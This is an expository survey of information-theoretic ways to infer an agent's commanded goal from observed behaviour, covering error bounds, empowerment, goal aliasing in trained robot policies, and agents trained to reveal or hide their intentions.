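In a log, each episode usually has its own command. Suppose instead that the dispatcher gives one command and the robot carries it out n times, starting from the corridor each time. The observer sees n reached states but has only one goal to identify. Assume for now that the trips are independent once the goal is fixed, so the outcome of one trip does not affect the outcome of the next.

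### How fast the information can grow

Under this assumption, n episodes carry at most n times as much information as one. The mutual information is the entropy of the whole sequence of states minus the entropy that remains once the goal is known. The first is at most n H(S'), because the entropy of a sequence never exceeds the sum of the entropies of its parts. The second is exactly n H(S' | G), because the trips are independent given the goal. So

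I(G; S'₁, …, S'ₙ) ≤ n I(G; S').

Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, combine this limit with the simple form of Fano's inequality to get a minimum error rate for any observer:

p_e ≥ 1 − (n I(G; S') + 1) / log₂ N.

The uneven three-room table gives 0.482 bits per episode, so the full form of Fano's inequality puts the minimum error at 26.7% after one episode, 11.3% after two and 1.7% after three. From the fourth episode on, the inequality sets no limit, because 4 × 0.482 bits is more than the 1.585 bits needed to identify the goal. The best decoder's actual error rates after one, two and three episodes are 36.7%, 26.3% and 18.7%. They fall more slowly than Fano's limit because later episodes partly repeat information from earlier ones.

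### The hardest pair of goals

How quickly does the error really fall? Suppose the order was for g. The Bayes-optimal decoder, with equally likely goals, picks a wrong goal g′ only if the observed states are at least as probable under g′ as under g. In other words, the likelihood ratio L between g′ and g must be at least 1. Whenever L is at least 1, so is Lˢ for any s between 0 and 1, so the chance of picking g′ is at most the average of Lˢ when the order is for g. Because the episodes are independent, this average is a product of n identical factors:

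P(guess g′ | g) ≤ [Σₓ p(x | g)¹⁻ˢ p(x | g′)ˢ]ⁿ.

The *Chernoff information* between two goals comes from the value of s that makes the factor smallest:

C(g, g′) = −ln min₀≤ₛ≤₁ Σₓ p(x | g)¹⁻ˢ p(x | g′)ˢ.

The chance of picking g′ is then at most e^(−nC(g, g′)). Adding up the wrong goals and averaging over the right ones gives the bound that Kim and colleagues prove:

p_e ≤ (1/N) Σ_g Σ_g′≠g e^(−nC(g, g′)).

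A simpler version sets s to one half, which makes the factor the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, Σₓ √(p(x | g) p(x | g′)). The coefficient is 1 for identical rows and 0 for rows with no reachable state in common. For rooms A and C, it is √(0.4 × 0.1) + 0 + √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.893.

| Pair of goals | Overlap after 1 episode | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.893 | 0.322 | 0.033 |
| B and C | 0.689 | 0.024 | 0.00001 |
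| A and B | 0.528 | 0.002 | under 0.00001 |

Each pair counts twice, once for each goal that could be the true one, so the error bound is two thirds of the column total. The bound is about 23% after 10 episodes and 2% after 30, and almost all of it comes from the pair A and C.

These bounds are loose, since the exact error rates are 5.3% and 0.3%. For two equally likely goals, the error is at most half the overlap, a result that *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (2012) credits to Kailath. Applying this result to every pair of goals halves the bounds to about 12% and 1%.

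The bound gives the correct long-run rate if it uses the best s for each pair. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) prove this in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* for a problem with the same structure, in which several workers label the same item and each worker has a confusion table. Their lower bound uses only the two labels that are hardest to tell apart. An observer who knew that the goal was either A or C would still have to choose between them, so in the long run no decoder for three goals can reduce its error faster than the best decoder for that pair. For A and C, the best s is about 0.70 and the Chernoff information is 0.122 nats, so in the long run about 19 more episodes cut the error tenfold.

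Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* that the prior does not change this rate. An observer who starts nearly sure of the wrong goal needs more episodes to identify the right one, but the error eventually falls at the same exponential rate.

Their main theorem also covers an observer who names a shortlist. With a shortlist of two, the rate depends on the hardest group of three goals rather than the hardest pair. In this example, the observer can leave B off the shortlist until the robot visits B, and then leave off A instead, since a robot sent to A never ends up at B. This shortlist misses the true goal only if the robot was sent to B and has never reached it. After three episodes the chance of that is 0.3³/3, or 0.9%, compared with an error of 18.7% for the best single guess.

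### Rows that are identical or nearly so

If two goals have identical rows, every sequence of states has the same probability under both. Their Chernoff information is zero, and the observer can only guess between them, however many episodes it watches. With N equally likely goals, its error rate therefore never falls below 1/N. If there are ten such goals, two with identical rows and the rest unmistakable, the observer is right 90% of the time, whether it watches one episode or a thousand. Identical rows can have several causes, which need different remedies.

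If two commands lead to slightly different distributions of final states, an observer can eventually tell them apart, but it may take a very large number of episodes. Suppose a robot ends in the left-hand room in 50% of episodes under one command and 51% under the other. The observer needs about 54,000 episodes to reduce the error rate to 1%.

### Why counting visits fails

An obvious extension of the identity decoder is to guess the room the robot reached most often. For a single episode, this is the same as the identity decoder, which is optimal for the uneven table. The success rates below are calculated from that made-up table and assume that the observer breaks ties at random.

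| Episodes | Best decoder | Most-visited room | Most-visited room, order for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 40% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 74.1% | 26.7% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 71% | 13.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% | 0% |

A robot sent to A ends up in C on 60% of its trips, so C becomes more certain to win the vote as the observer counts more trips. Whether the identity decoder is optimal for one episode depends on how the entries within each column of the table compare, while a vote over many episodes compares the entries within a row. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives the general rule for independent votes. As the number of votes grows, the chance that the correct option wins tends to 1 if it is the most likely vote and to 0 if another option is more likely.

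The overall success rate first rises because voting quickly becomes reliable for B and C, then falls as the remaining lucky guesses for A disappear. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe the same pattern in language models that answer a question many times and return the most common answer. Accuracy can decline before it levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that when gpt-4.1-mini attempted each problem nine times, a wrong answer outvoted the right one on 28.4% of problems.

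Voting does work when the robot spreads its misses evenly. If a robot reaches the commanded room on 40% of trips and each of the other two on 30%, the commanded room will eventually win the vote, even though this robot succeeds no more often than the robot sent to A. Even then, voting can waste evidence. Gao and colleagues show that when some votes are more reliable than others, counting them equally gives a worse error exponent than using a decoder that takes their reliability into account.

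For each goal, the best decoder multiplies together the probabilities of all the observed states. Each visit to A multiplies the odds of A over C by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each visit to C multiplies them by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so one visit to A outweighs four visits to C. If the robot ends in A twice and in C eight times, the observer should guess A, which has a probability of about 62%.

This makes the decoder sensitive to errors in the table, especially zeros. Suppose the robot reaches B on 1% of its trips when sent to A, but the calibration log contains no such trip. Over 30 episodes, the robot has a 26% chance of reaching B at least once, and an observer who trusts the zero would then rule out A permanently. Smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count in the log, avoids this.

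### Equal accuracy and unequal regret

Kim and colleagues apply this theory to assistive control, in which a robot uses brain activity or other signals to infer what its user wants. Here the goal is the user's intention, and the observations are labels that a decoder assigns to the signals, not states that an agent has reached. The confusion table gives the probability of each label under each intention. At every step, the robot moves toward the goal that currently looks most probable.

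They measure *regret*, the extra cost compared with a robot that knows the goal from the start. If every wrong guess costs something, and never more than a fixed amount, regret is bounded above and below by multiples of the expected number of wrong guesses. Summing their error bound over all future steps gives

U = (1/N) Σ_g Σ_g′≠g 1 / (e^C(g, g′) − 1).

For the uneven three-room table, U is about 6.9, so an observer who guesses again after every episode will make fewer than seven wrong guesses on average, however many episodes it watches. If two rows are identical, U is infinite and the wrong guesses keep accumulating.

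The cleanest test is a simulation with four goals and five confusion tables, all with a single-label accuracy of 50%. The tables have the same diagonal but distribute the errors differently, so that one pair of goals becomes progressively harder to tell apart. As it did, average regret over 600 steps rose from 22.7 to 162.6.

They then ran the same kind of simulated robot with confusion tables from real classifiers. For 17 classifiers of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, accuracy explained about 70% of the variation in regret and the logarithm of U explained 89%. For NinaPro, a set of muscle, motion and glove recordings of hand movements, the figures were 66% and 76%. In both datasets, when two classifiers had nearly the same accuracy, comparing their U values identified the one with the higher regret about 77% of the time.

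That advantage mostly disappeared when all the classifiers used the same kind of signal. Their errors then had a similar pattern, so accuracy and the hardest pair's Chernoff information rose and fell together. On a large set of brain recordings, U picked the worse of two equally accurate classifiers only 56% of the time, close to chance. With muscle signals alone, accuracy ranked the classifiers better than U did. The muscle-signal tables came from only 35 test trials spread over 23 movements. After smoothing, many of their rows were equal, which made U infinite in 338 of 440 cases. U depends on small differences between rows, so it needs more calibration data than accuracy does.

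The paper's most striking example comes from one person's brain recordings. Two classifiers each got 20 of 57 validation trials right (35.1%), but U was 99.4 for one and 170.5 for the other. In simulations based on a later session, their regrets were 11.3 and 108.8. U correctly predicted which classifier would do better, but their accuracies in the later session also differed, at 48.3% and 34.7%, so some of the difference in regret may reflect accuracy. Kim and colleagues offer the pair as an illustration, and the simulation with fixed accuracy is much stronger evidence.

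### When the observations are not independent

The n observations might instead be successive moments of a single trajectory, which are rarely independent. If the three-room robot stays where it first arrives, thirty observations give no more information than one. The best decoder's error remains 36.7%, while the bound for independent episodes would cap it at about 2%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their theory excludes dependence over time and expect this to make their bounds conservative, but the robot example shows that the upper bound on error can be far too low.

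Dependence between episodes can also break the linear limit on information. Suppose a robot picks one of two rooms at random on its first trip. On its second trip, it returns to the same room under order A and goes to the other room under order B. Each reached state alone carries 0 bits about the order, but together they carry the full bit.

An observer can still calculate the overlap when each state in a trajectory depends only on the previous one. In *A distance function for stochastic matrices*, Lee, Tiňo and Styles (2024) multiply the two tables of transition probabilities, one for each goal, entry by entry and take the square root of each product. Repeated multiplication by the resulting matrix gives the overlap between longer and longer trajectories. If every eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 in absolute value, the overlap shrinks to zero and the observer can eventually tell the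 goals apart.

Suppose a robot patrols two rooms. Under order A, it leaves room A with probability 0.1 at each step and room B with probability 0.3. Under order B, these probabilities are swapped. The eigenvalue is 0.967, so each step reduces the overlap by about 3%. Observations of the same robot spaced far enough apart to be independent would each reduce it by 13%, about as much as four successive steps.

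Starting a new episode does not guarantee independence either, because a hidden condition may persist. Bay and Yearick use a standard formula from survey statistics for the effective number of samples, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between episodes. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand episodes provide less information than ten independent ones. The formula applies to estimating a success rate, not to choosing a goal.

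To infer the goal, the observer needs to know what the episodes have in common. Suppose the door to A sticks all day on 60% of days and works perfectly on the others. Trips to A succeed 40% of the time overall, but on a bad day every trip to A ends in C. After 30 trips ending in C in one day, an observer who assumes the trips are independent puts the odds at about 5,600 to 1 that the order was for C rather than A. An observer who knows about the door puts them at about 485 to 1 in favour of A, because a robot sent to C would almost certainly have strayed at least once.

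## Finding out why a goal cannot be recovered

When two goals have identical rows in the confusion table, watching more episodes does not help the observer tell them apart. The remedy depends on why the rows are identical, which the table does not show.

In the earlier building, with four equally likely rooms on two corridors, a robot that always takes the correct corridor could still end in the wrong room for three different reasons. As before, it might enter one of that corridor's two rooms at random. It might head for the commanded room but be carried by a faulty floor into either room with equal probability. Or it might visit the commanded room and then pick one of the two rooms at random for its final step. The confusion table is the same in all three cases, and the final room gives 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the goal. But the first case requires changing the robot's policy,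 the second requires repairing the floor, and the third only requires observing the robot earlier.

### Two causes of lost information

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate these cases by sorting goals into behaviour classes. Two goals belong to the same class if the policy gives every action the same probability under both, whatever history the agent could have met on the way. Write Z for the class of the commanded goal and ξ for the full sequence of states. Their Proposition 1 is

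H(G | ξ) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | ξ).

H(G | Z) measures *goal-policy aliasing*, where different goals produce the same behaviour. H(Z | ξ) measures *policy-trajectory ambiguity*, where different behaviours produce indistinguishable outcomes.

The goal G determines its class Z, so H(G | ξ) = H(G, Z | ξ), which the chain rule splits into H(Z | ξ) + H(G | Z, ξ). The probability of a sequence of states ξ depends only on the policy and the environment. Goals in the same class share a policy, and the environment does not depend on the goal, so the sequence can't help an observer choose between goals in the same class. The last term therefore equals H(G | Z).

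I(G; ξ) therefore cannot exceed H(Z), the uncertainty about the class. If a hundred equally likely goals produce only two behaviours, the observer starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty and can learn at most 1 bit, however reliably the agent acts. Learning the full bit requires fifty goals in each class. If 99 goals share one behaviour and one has the other, the limit drops to 0.08 bits. In either case, the observer's best guess is right at most 2% of the time, because the observer can name only one goal per behaviour.

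The same algebra works for an observer who sees only the reached state S', and the ambiguity then splits again:

H(G | S') = H(G | Z) + [H(Z | S') − H(Z | ξ)] + H(Z | ξ).

The bracket is the uncertainty that the full sequence of states would remove. The three robots each lose their missing bit to a different term:

| What the robot does in the correct corridor | Aliasing | Ambiguity the full sequence removes | Ambiguity that remains |
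|---|---|---|---|
| Enters either room at random | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Visits the commanded room, then picks either room | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Heads for the commanded room on a faulty floor | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

### Choosing a remedy

Fixing aliasing usually requires a different policy. To detect it, an investigator needs access to the agent's current policy, and can then put the agent in the same state under two commands and compare its action probabilities.

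Sometimes the environment forces the aliasing. In the earlier example from Modirshanechi and colleagues with three goals and two actions, two of the goals have to share an action, and the next state provides 0.918 bits of information about the goal. If the agent instead tossed a coin whenever the goal was the unreachable one, each goal would produce a different behaviour, but the information would drop to 0.667 bits because the coin toss would add more ambiguity than it removed. Only another action with its own distinct outcome would let the observer tell all three goals apart.

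When the behaviours differ but the observer can't see the difference, the easiest thing to try is collecting better evidence. On the faulty floor, a record of which door the robot headed for would reveal the goal completely. The robot would still end up in the wrong room half the time, so a dispatcher who wants it to reach the right one has to repair the floor. Modirshanechi and colleagues make a similar distinction for control. Learning can help an agent that ignores its goals in a controllable environment, but no policy helps if actions don't affect what happens.

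Under the strict definition of a behaviour class, even a slight difference in action probabilities separates two commands. A neural network's probabilities nearly always differ slightly between commands, so its aliasing is zero by this definition and the whole loss counts as ambiguity, even when the policy causes the loss. For trained networks, a graded measure such as I(A; G | S) is more useful. It is the information that the next action A gives about the goal G to someone who knows the current state S.

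### Directed information

The goal influences the states only through the actions, so the information that actions carry into states should limit how much goal information any policy can get through a given environment. The data-processing inequality would give this limit directly if goal → actions → states were a Markov chain, but the chain fails when actions respond to states. For example, the earlier robot starts in a random room and then stays or crosses over, and its action alone carries no information about its final room.

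Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal, action and state do not form a Markov chain. In one version, the agent's goal is heads or tails, a coin lands at random, and the agent's only action is to report whether the result matches its goal. The coin alone reveals nothing about the goal, but an observer who sees the coin and hears "match" can infer it. In a Markov chain, the goal and the state would be independent once the action is known. Here, knowing the action makes them dependent, because the action depends on both.

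Ordinary mutual information can also overstate how much an agent's actions affect the states it reaches. Derpich, Silva and Østergaard (2013), in *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems*, discuss a channel whose input always copies its last output. Suppose a fair coin is tossed ten times and each action after the first repeats the previous toss. The actions have no effect on the coin, but they share 9 bits with the tosses because they record nine of them.

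*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, avoids both problems by respecting the order of events. Over T steps it is

I(A → ξ) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the next state when the earlier states are already known. It leaves out later actions because they may be reactions to that state. The copied coin tosses give 0 bits. The robot that stays or crosses gives 1 bit, because someone who knows its starting room can work out its final room from its action. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) explains that mutual information is the sum of this forward flow and a feedback flow from earlier states to actions, so the two measures are equal when there is no feedback.

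### From attainment to empowerment

With directed information in place, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities for a fixed starting state:

floor from goal attainment ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment.

The floor is Fano's bound applied to how reliably the agent attains its goals, for equally likely goals that don't overlap.

The middle inequality replaces the failed data-processing argument. For someone who knows the past states and the actions so far, the goal adds nothing to the prediction of the next state, because the environment responds to actions and not to commands. Counting the goal as an extra input therefore leaves the directed information unchanged. Separating the goal's contribution from the rest gives

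I(A → ξ) = I(G; ξ) + I(A → ξ | G).

The last term covers variation in the actions that affects the states but is unrelated to the goal. For example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between two routes to its room adds 1 bit. A deterministic policy adds none, so all of its directed information is about the goal. Conditioned on the goal, its directed information is zero however skilfully the agent acts, so the paper warns against treating the quantity as the amount of control exerted.

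*Empowerment* is the most directed information that any way of choosing actions could generate, so an agent's actual behaviour can't generate more. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced empowerment in 2005, considered only action sequences fixed in advance and looked only at the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the actions respond to states and count the whole trajectory. The difference matters if, for example, the environment drops a robot into one of two rooms at random and then lets it stay or cross. No plan fixed in advance changes its chances of ending up in either room, so the 2005 measure is 0 bits, although a robot that looks around first can reveal 1 bit about its goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the original measure does limit the goal information in the final state when every action has a certain outcome. Even then, it may be impossible to reach the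 limit. In the example with three goals and two actions, empowerment is 1 bit, which is more than any policy can reveal about the goal.

If the upper limit on empowerment is too low to distinguish all the goals, that limit explains part of the failure. Empowerment over T steps is at most T times the logarithm of the number of actions, so an agent with four actions per step needs at least five steps for its states to identify one of 1,024 equally likely goals. With fewer steps, retraining cannot make the goal fully recoverable from the states.

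### The toggle board

A high ceiling, by contrast, guarantees nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board of seven switches, which none of the person's possible goals involve. An assisting robot decides whether the doors or the switches work:

| Assistant's choice | Empowerment | Goal information | Success rate |
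|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, doors blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors work, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

When the switches work, the person can flip any one of the seven or leave them all alone. That gives eight distinguishable outcomes per step, or 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits over three steps. But a person who wants to enter a room keeps trying a blocked door, and the states are the same whichever door they try. When the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay out, which gives 13 possible trajectories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.

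An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block the doors. We can make its preference for the board as strong as we like by adding switches or steps. The person could use the switches to signal the goal, but the signal would convey at most 2 bits and would not open a door.

The behaviour classes show why the goal cannot be recovered. The person tries a different door for each goal, so there is no aliasing, and both bits of uncertainty about the goal come from ambiguity. An observer who recorded which door the person tried would know the goal at once. The person needs the assistant to unblock the doors.

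### Random environments

The toggle board is deliberately extreme. The 50,000 random one-step situations mentioned earlier show how the quantities relate in less contrived settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues grouped these situations into 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In each state, the agent takes one of eight actions and ends in one of five outcomes, any of which can be the goal. The researchers drew each action's outcome probabilities at random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely. For each goal, the agent picks the action most likely to achieve it.

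The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, compared with 0.497 bits for goal information and 0.274 bits for the floor. Directed information equals goal information because the agent's choices are deterministic. The agent revealed 85% of the information the environment allowed, but only about a fifth of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal.

Ambiguity accounted for 1.687 of the missing bits and aliasing for 0.138. Aliasing, where one action is the best choice for two or more goals, occurred in about a third of the states. When it affected a single pair of goals, the loss was 0.4 bits. Most of the loss in these environments therefore comes from noisy outcomes, and a better policy could do little to reduce it.

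The researchers also asked whether the three quantities rank states in the same order. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Within an environment, τ averaged 0.751 between empowerment and goal information, 0.619 between goal information and the floor, and 0.581 between empowerment and the floor. Empowerment and goal information picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, while goal information and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so the paper understates this agreement by comparing it to a coin flip. Near misses were also common, and the state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal information.

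The design favours agreement, as the paper acknowledges. Every outcome is a candidate goal, so an agent cannot have influence that no goal requires, as it could with the switches. Each goal also keeps its proper label, which rules out the relabelling that makes information differ from success. Agreement weakened as the environments grew, with τ between empowerment and goal information falling from 0.863 for three goals and four actions to 0.700 for eight goals and twelve actions.

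### How trained policies lose the goal

The simulated agent always picks the best action for its goal, but trained agents may respond to their commands too weakly or not at all. The small amount of aliasing in the simulation is therefore little evidence about trained agents.

One cause is training data in which the scene predicts the instruction. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open it, a policy can learn to open cabinets without using the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as I(L; A | V) ≤ H(L | V), where L is the instruction, A the action and V the scene. When the scene predicts the instruction, H(L | V) is close to zero, so the policy cannot learn from the data to depend on the instruction.

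A robot policy trained on images alone succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy that also received instructions. On a benchmark where the same scene goes with several tasks, the image-only policy succeeded 9.8% of the time and the policy with instructions 97.4%. The household result shows that a policy could do nearly as well on those tasks without instructions, but it doesn't prove that the policy with instructions ignored them.

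Changing the command partway through a task is a more direct test. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReSteer* with three robot policies that each completed over 90% of single tasks. After a change of instruction, the policies completed the new task only 25%, 30% and 40% of the time. They often carried on with the original task. For example, a robot already moving toward the oven would close it even when the new command was to put a bowl in the sink. An observer who starts watching at that point would recover the old command instead of the current one. These low success rates somewhat overstate the aliasing, because a robot may respond to the new command and still fail. The paper's remedy, adding training examples that pair the same state with different instructions and actions, raised success after a switch by about 10 percentage points in simulation.

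Long horizons weaken the link between goal and action in another way. With hindsight relabelling, the training goal for a recorded action is a state that the agent reached later. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* proves that choosing a state further ahead never increases the information it carries about the action. Information is lost when different paths lead to the same state. Suppose a robot moves three cubes to their places in any order, with all orders equally common. The state after the first move shows which cube the robot moved first, which is 1.585 bits of information, but the final arrangement gives no information about which cube was first.

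An agent that can start with any cube loses nothing by ignoring the final arrangement at first. The harm comes when training on distant goals makes the policy worse at reaching nearby ones. In the paper's experiments, even when a planner gave every policy the same nearby targets, those that had learned by imitating actions toward distant goals did much worse. The drop was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained long-horizon policies to match how a short-horizon policy's actions respond to small changes in the state. This raised success on a three-cube task from 4% to 30%. It also made the policies more sensitive to their goals, although the researchers measured sensitivity only to small changes and did not estimate I(A; G | S).

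A policy may also never receive the full goal. Some agents have a high-level planner that passes a compressed code for the next target to a low-level controller. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* how such a code can merge goals that need different actions. On a number line, goals one step to the left and one step to the right are equally far away. A code that records only distance is enough to predict how long the agent will take, but the controller receives the same input for both goals, so it must act the same way. Retraining the controller can't make it distinguish the two goals unless the code changes too.

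If Z now stands for the code, the loss is I(A; G | S, Z), the information about the best action that the goal contains and the code leaves out. Hyeon and colleagues calculated this loss exactly in a small grid world with two cubes, where it tracked success much more closely than the code's ability to predict a state's value did. In larger simulations, replacing codes trained to predict value with codes trained to predict actions raised success from 16% to 41% on a three-cube task and from 1% to 28% with four cubes. Passing on the complete goal loses no information, but success on the three-cube task was then only 23%. The planner has to predict whatever it passes on, and the complete goal contains many details that make this harder without helping the controller choose an action.

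## Agents trained to make their goal easier or harder to infer

The trained policies described so far lost goal information by accident. A designer can also deliberately train a policy to make its goal easier or harder to infer, by making the rows of the confusion table more or less distinct.

### A policy and a decoder that learn together

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, wanted an agent to reach goals given as images without anyone writing a reward function for it. Rewarding the agent for matching the goal image pixel by pixel works badly, because images also differ in ways the agent can't control. Their system, DISCERN, instead maximises the information between the commanded goal and the state at the end of the episode:

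I(G; S') = H(G) + E[log p(G | S')] ≥ H(G) + E[log q(G | S')].

The right-hand side is the variational bound used earlier for logged episodes, and q is a learned decoder. Neither the policy nor the decoder affects H(G), so training only has to raise the last term. In principle, the agent's reward at the end of an episode is log q(G | S'), which is higher when the decoder assigns more probability to the true goal. Meanwhile, the decoder learns to classify final states by goal.

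In the uneven three-room table, with the exact posterior as decoder, a robot sent to A receives a reward of log₂ 0.57 = −0.81 for reaching A and log₂ 0.40 = −1.32 for ending in C, so it learns to avoid C if it can. As it ends in C less often when sent to A, C becomes a clearer sign that the order was for C. The decoder adjusts, and the penalty for ending in C when sent to A grows.

Warde-Farley and colleagues describe this as a cooperative game between an "imitator", the policy, and a "teacher", the decoder. The imitator receives a goal and acts for a fixed number of steps. The teacher is given only the final state and assigns a probability to each candidate goal. Both are trained to make the probability of the true goal high.

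The game alone would allow any code, including one where the imitator always goes to B to signal A. DISCERN's decoder prevents this by using the same network to turn the final state and each candidate goal into vectors, then scoring each candidate by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the final state's. No candidate can score higher than the reached state itself, so the decoder can never score another goal above the one the identity decoder would choose. It can still learn to treat two different images as equivalent.

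The agent drew its goals from a store of 1,024 past observations, and the decoder had to pick the true goal from a set of five. Perfect accuracy on this task would guarantee only log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information about the goal, while identifying one of the 1,024 observations can take up to 10 bits. The reward was the similarity score, with negative values set to zero, because this was less noisy than the log probability. For a quarter of the episodes, the researchers relabelled the goal as a state from the end of the episode.

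DISCERN reached a large fraction of its goals in two Atari games, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. A goal counted as reached if the player's character finished within 10% of the playable area of its position in the goal image, in each direction. Three agents with the same policy design but other rewards, including pixel distance, did not reliably reach goals in either game. In *Seaquest*, DISCERN matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, which it could not control.

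Both the learned reward and the relabelling seem necessary. With relabelling alone, the agent reached 12% of goals in *Seaquest* and 11.4% in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about as many as a random policy. With the learned reward alone, it reached 11.4% and 8%. Warde-Farley and colleagues call these two comparisons preliminary.

DISCERN beat the other methods on several but not all of the simulated control tasks, which were tested with 100 goal images and 20 attempts at each. When it had to balance a pole on a cart, it learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle, so an observer could recover only the commanded position from the final state. These experiments measure how well the agent reaches its goals, which could differ from how well a separate observer can name them.

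### Adding or subtracting goal information

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, avoid training a decoder. They add an information term to the agent's ordinary objective:

J = E[reward] + β I.

Training rewards the agent for revealing its goal when β is positive and for hiding it when β is negative. The term I is either action information or state information. *Action information*, I(A; G | S), is the earlier measure of how much the agent's actions depend on its goal. *State information*, I(S; G), is how much the visited states reveal about the goal to an observer who can't see the actions.

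An agent's actions and states can reveal very different amounts about its goal. On the faulty floor from the earlier example, the robot's action reveals the goal but its next state doesn't. If a robot enters a corridor only under order A, and then rolls straight ahead as it would under any order, its state reveals the goal and its action adds nothing.

Action information is easier to optimise than state information, which requires counting how often the agent visits each state under each goal. To calculate action information, the method compares the agent's action probabilities under the current goal with their average over all goals. If a robot turns left at a junction 90% of the time under order A and 10% under order B, the average is 50% and the action information is 0.531 bits.

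The method for action information weights the goals by their prior probabilities, even in states that already reveal the goal, so it can overstate the true I(A; G | S). When β is negative, the penalty still limits the true quantity, but when β is positive, the agent may receive a bonus for signals that give the observer no new information.

Strouse and colleagues tested both versions on a five-by-five grid with two possible goals, the top left and top right corners. They trained one agent, Alice, alone and with knowledge of the goal, then froze her policy and trained a second agent, Bob, which had to infer the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice's training had penalised goal information than when it had rewarded that information. Under the penalty, Alice also reached the goal first more often, by a similar margin. With β set to zero, the results fell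 between the two, closer to those with the reward. These figures come from five Alices of each kind, each paired with the best of ten Bobs.

Alice gave up no reward for this, because many shortest paths lead to each corner. From the middle of the bottom row, either corner is six moves away. A cooperative Alice reveals the goal with its first move, while a competitive one can make the same first four moves under both goals and reveal nothing until the fifth. An observer who looks only at the final state gets the same confusion table in both cases, with a 1 in each diagonal entry. By Fano's inequality, Alice could make that state less informative only by failing more often. An observer who looks after four moves gets 1 bit of information about the goal from the cooperative Alice and none from the competitive one.

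In a second game, delaying the observer's inference did require a longer route. Each agent needed a key to open a door, and Bob had the shorter route. When trained with β at zero or above, Alice took its own shortest route, and Bob tied or won in nearly every episode. In about half of the training runs with a negative β, Alice took a longer route and revealed its goal later. In those runs, Bob tied or won in well under half of the episodes.

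Some designers penalise goal information for reasons unrelated to observers. In *INFOBOT*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) subtract β I(A; G | S) from the reward so that an agent learns habits that work for many goals and departs from them only where the goal matters, such as at the junction of a T-shaped maze. They trained agents to find an object in small rooms and tested them in larger ones. The penalised agent succeeded 81% of the time in the medium rooms and 61% in the largest, compared with 56% and 36% for a standard agent. Such an agent's actions reveal little about its goal except at junctions, so an observer should watch it there.

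### Legible motion

Robotics researchers call motion *legible* if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, use a score that follows work by Anca Dragan and colleagues from 2013. For a trajectory of length T toward the goal g, it is

legibility = ∫ P(g | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt.

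This is the observer's average belief in the true goal, with more weight on earlier moments. The observer assumes that the agent prefers efficient paths. For each candidate goal, it calculates the detour, which is the length of the path so far plus the shortest remaining path to that goal, minus the length of the shortest path from the start. With equal priors, the probability of a goal is proportional to e^(−detour).

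On the five-by-five grid, an agent that starts in the middle of the bottom row and moves left is still on a shortest path to the top left corner, but has added two moves to its route to the top right. The observer's belief in the top left goal rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 88%, and a second move left raises it to 98%, while moving up first leaves it at 50%. Both paths take six moves and end at the same goal, but when the score is calculated step by step, the path that goes left first scores 0.95 and the path that goes up first scores 0.53.

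If the observer sees the whole trajectory, mutual information is the same for these paths, since each reveals the full bit by the end. It also does not depend on which outcome stands for which goal, as in the example of the rewired robot. Legibility does depend on this, because the observer's model assumes that the agent moves efficiently toward its goal, so the legibility score is only as good as that model.

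Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, distinguish legible from *predictable* motion. Legible motion maximises P(goal | path), while predictable motion maximises P(path | goal), which makes it the motion an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two coincide when an efficient path to one goal would make no sense for any other, as when the goals are at opposite ends of a hallway. They also model inattention by dividing the detour by a number λ. Raising λ from 1 to 4 lowers the observer's belief from 88% to 62% after the first move left.

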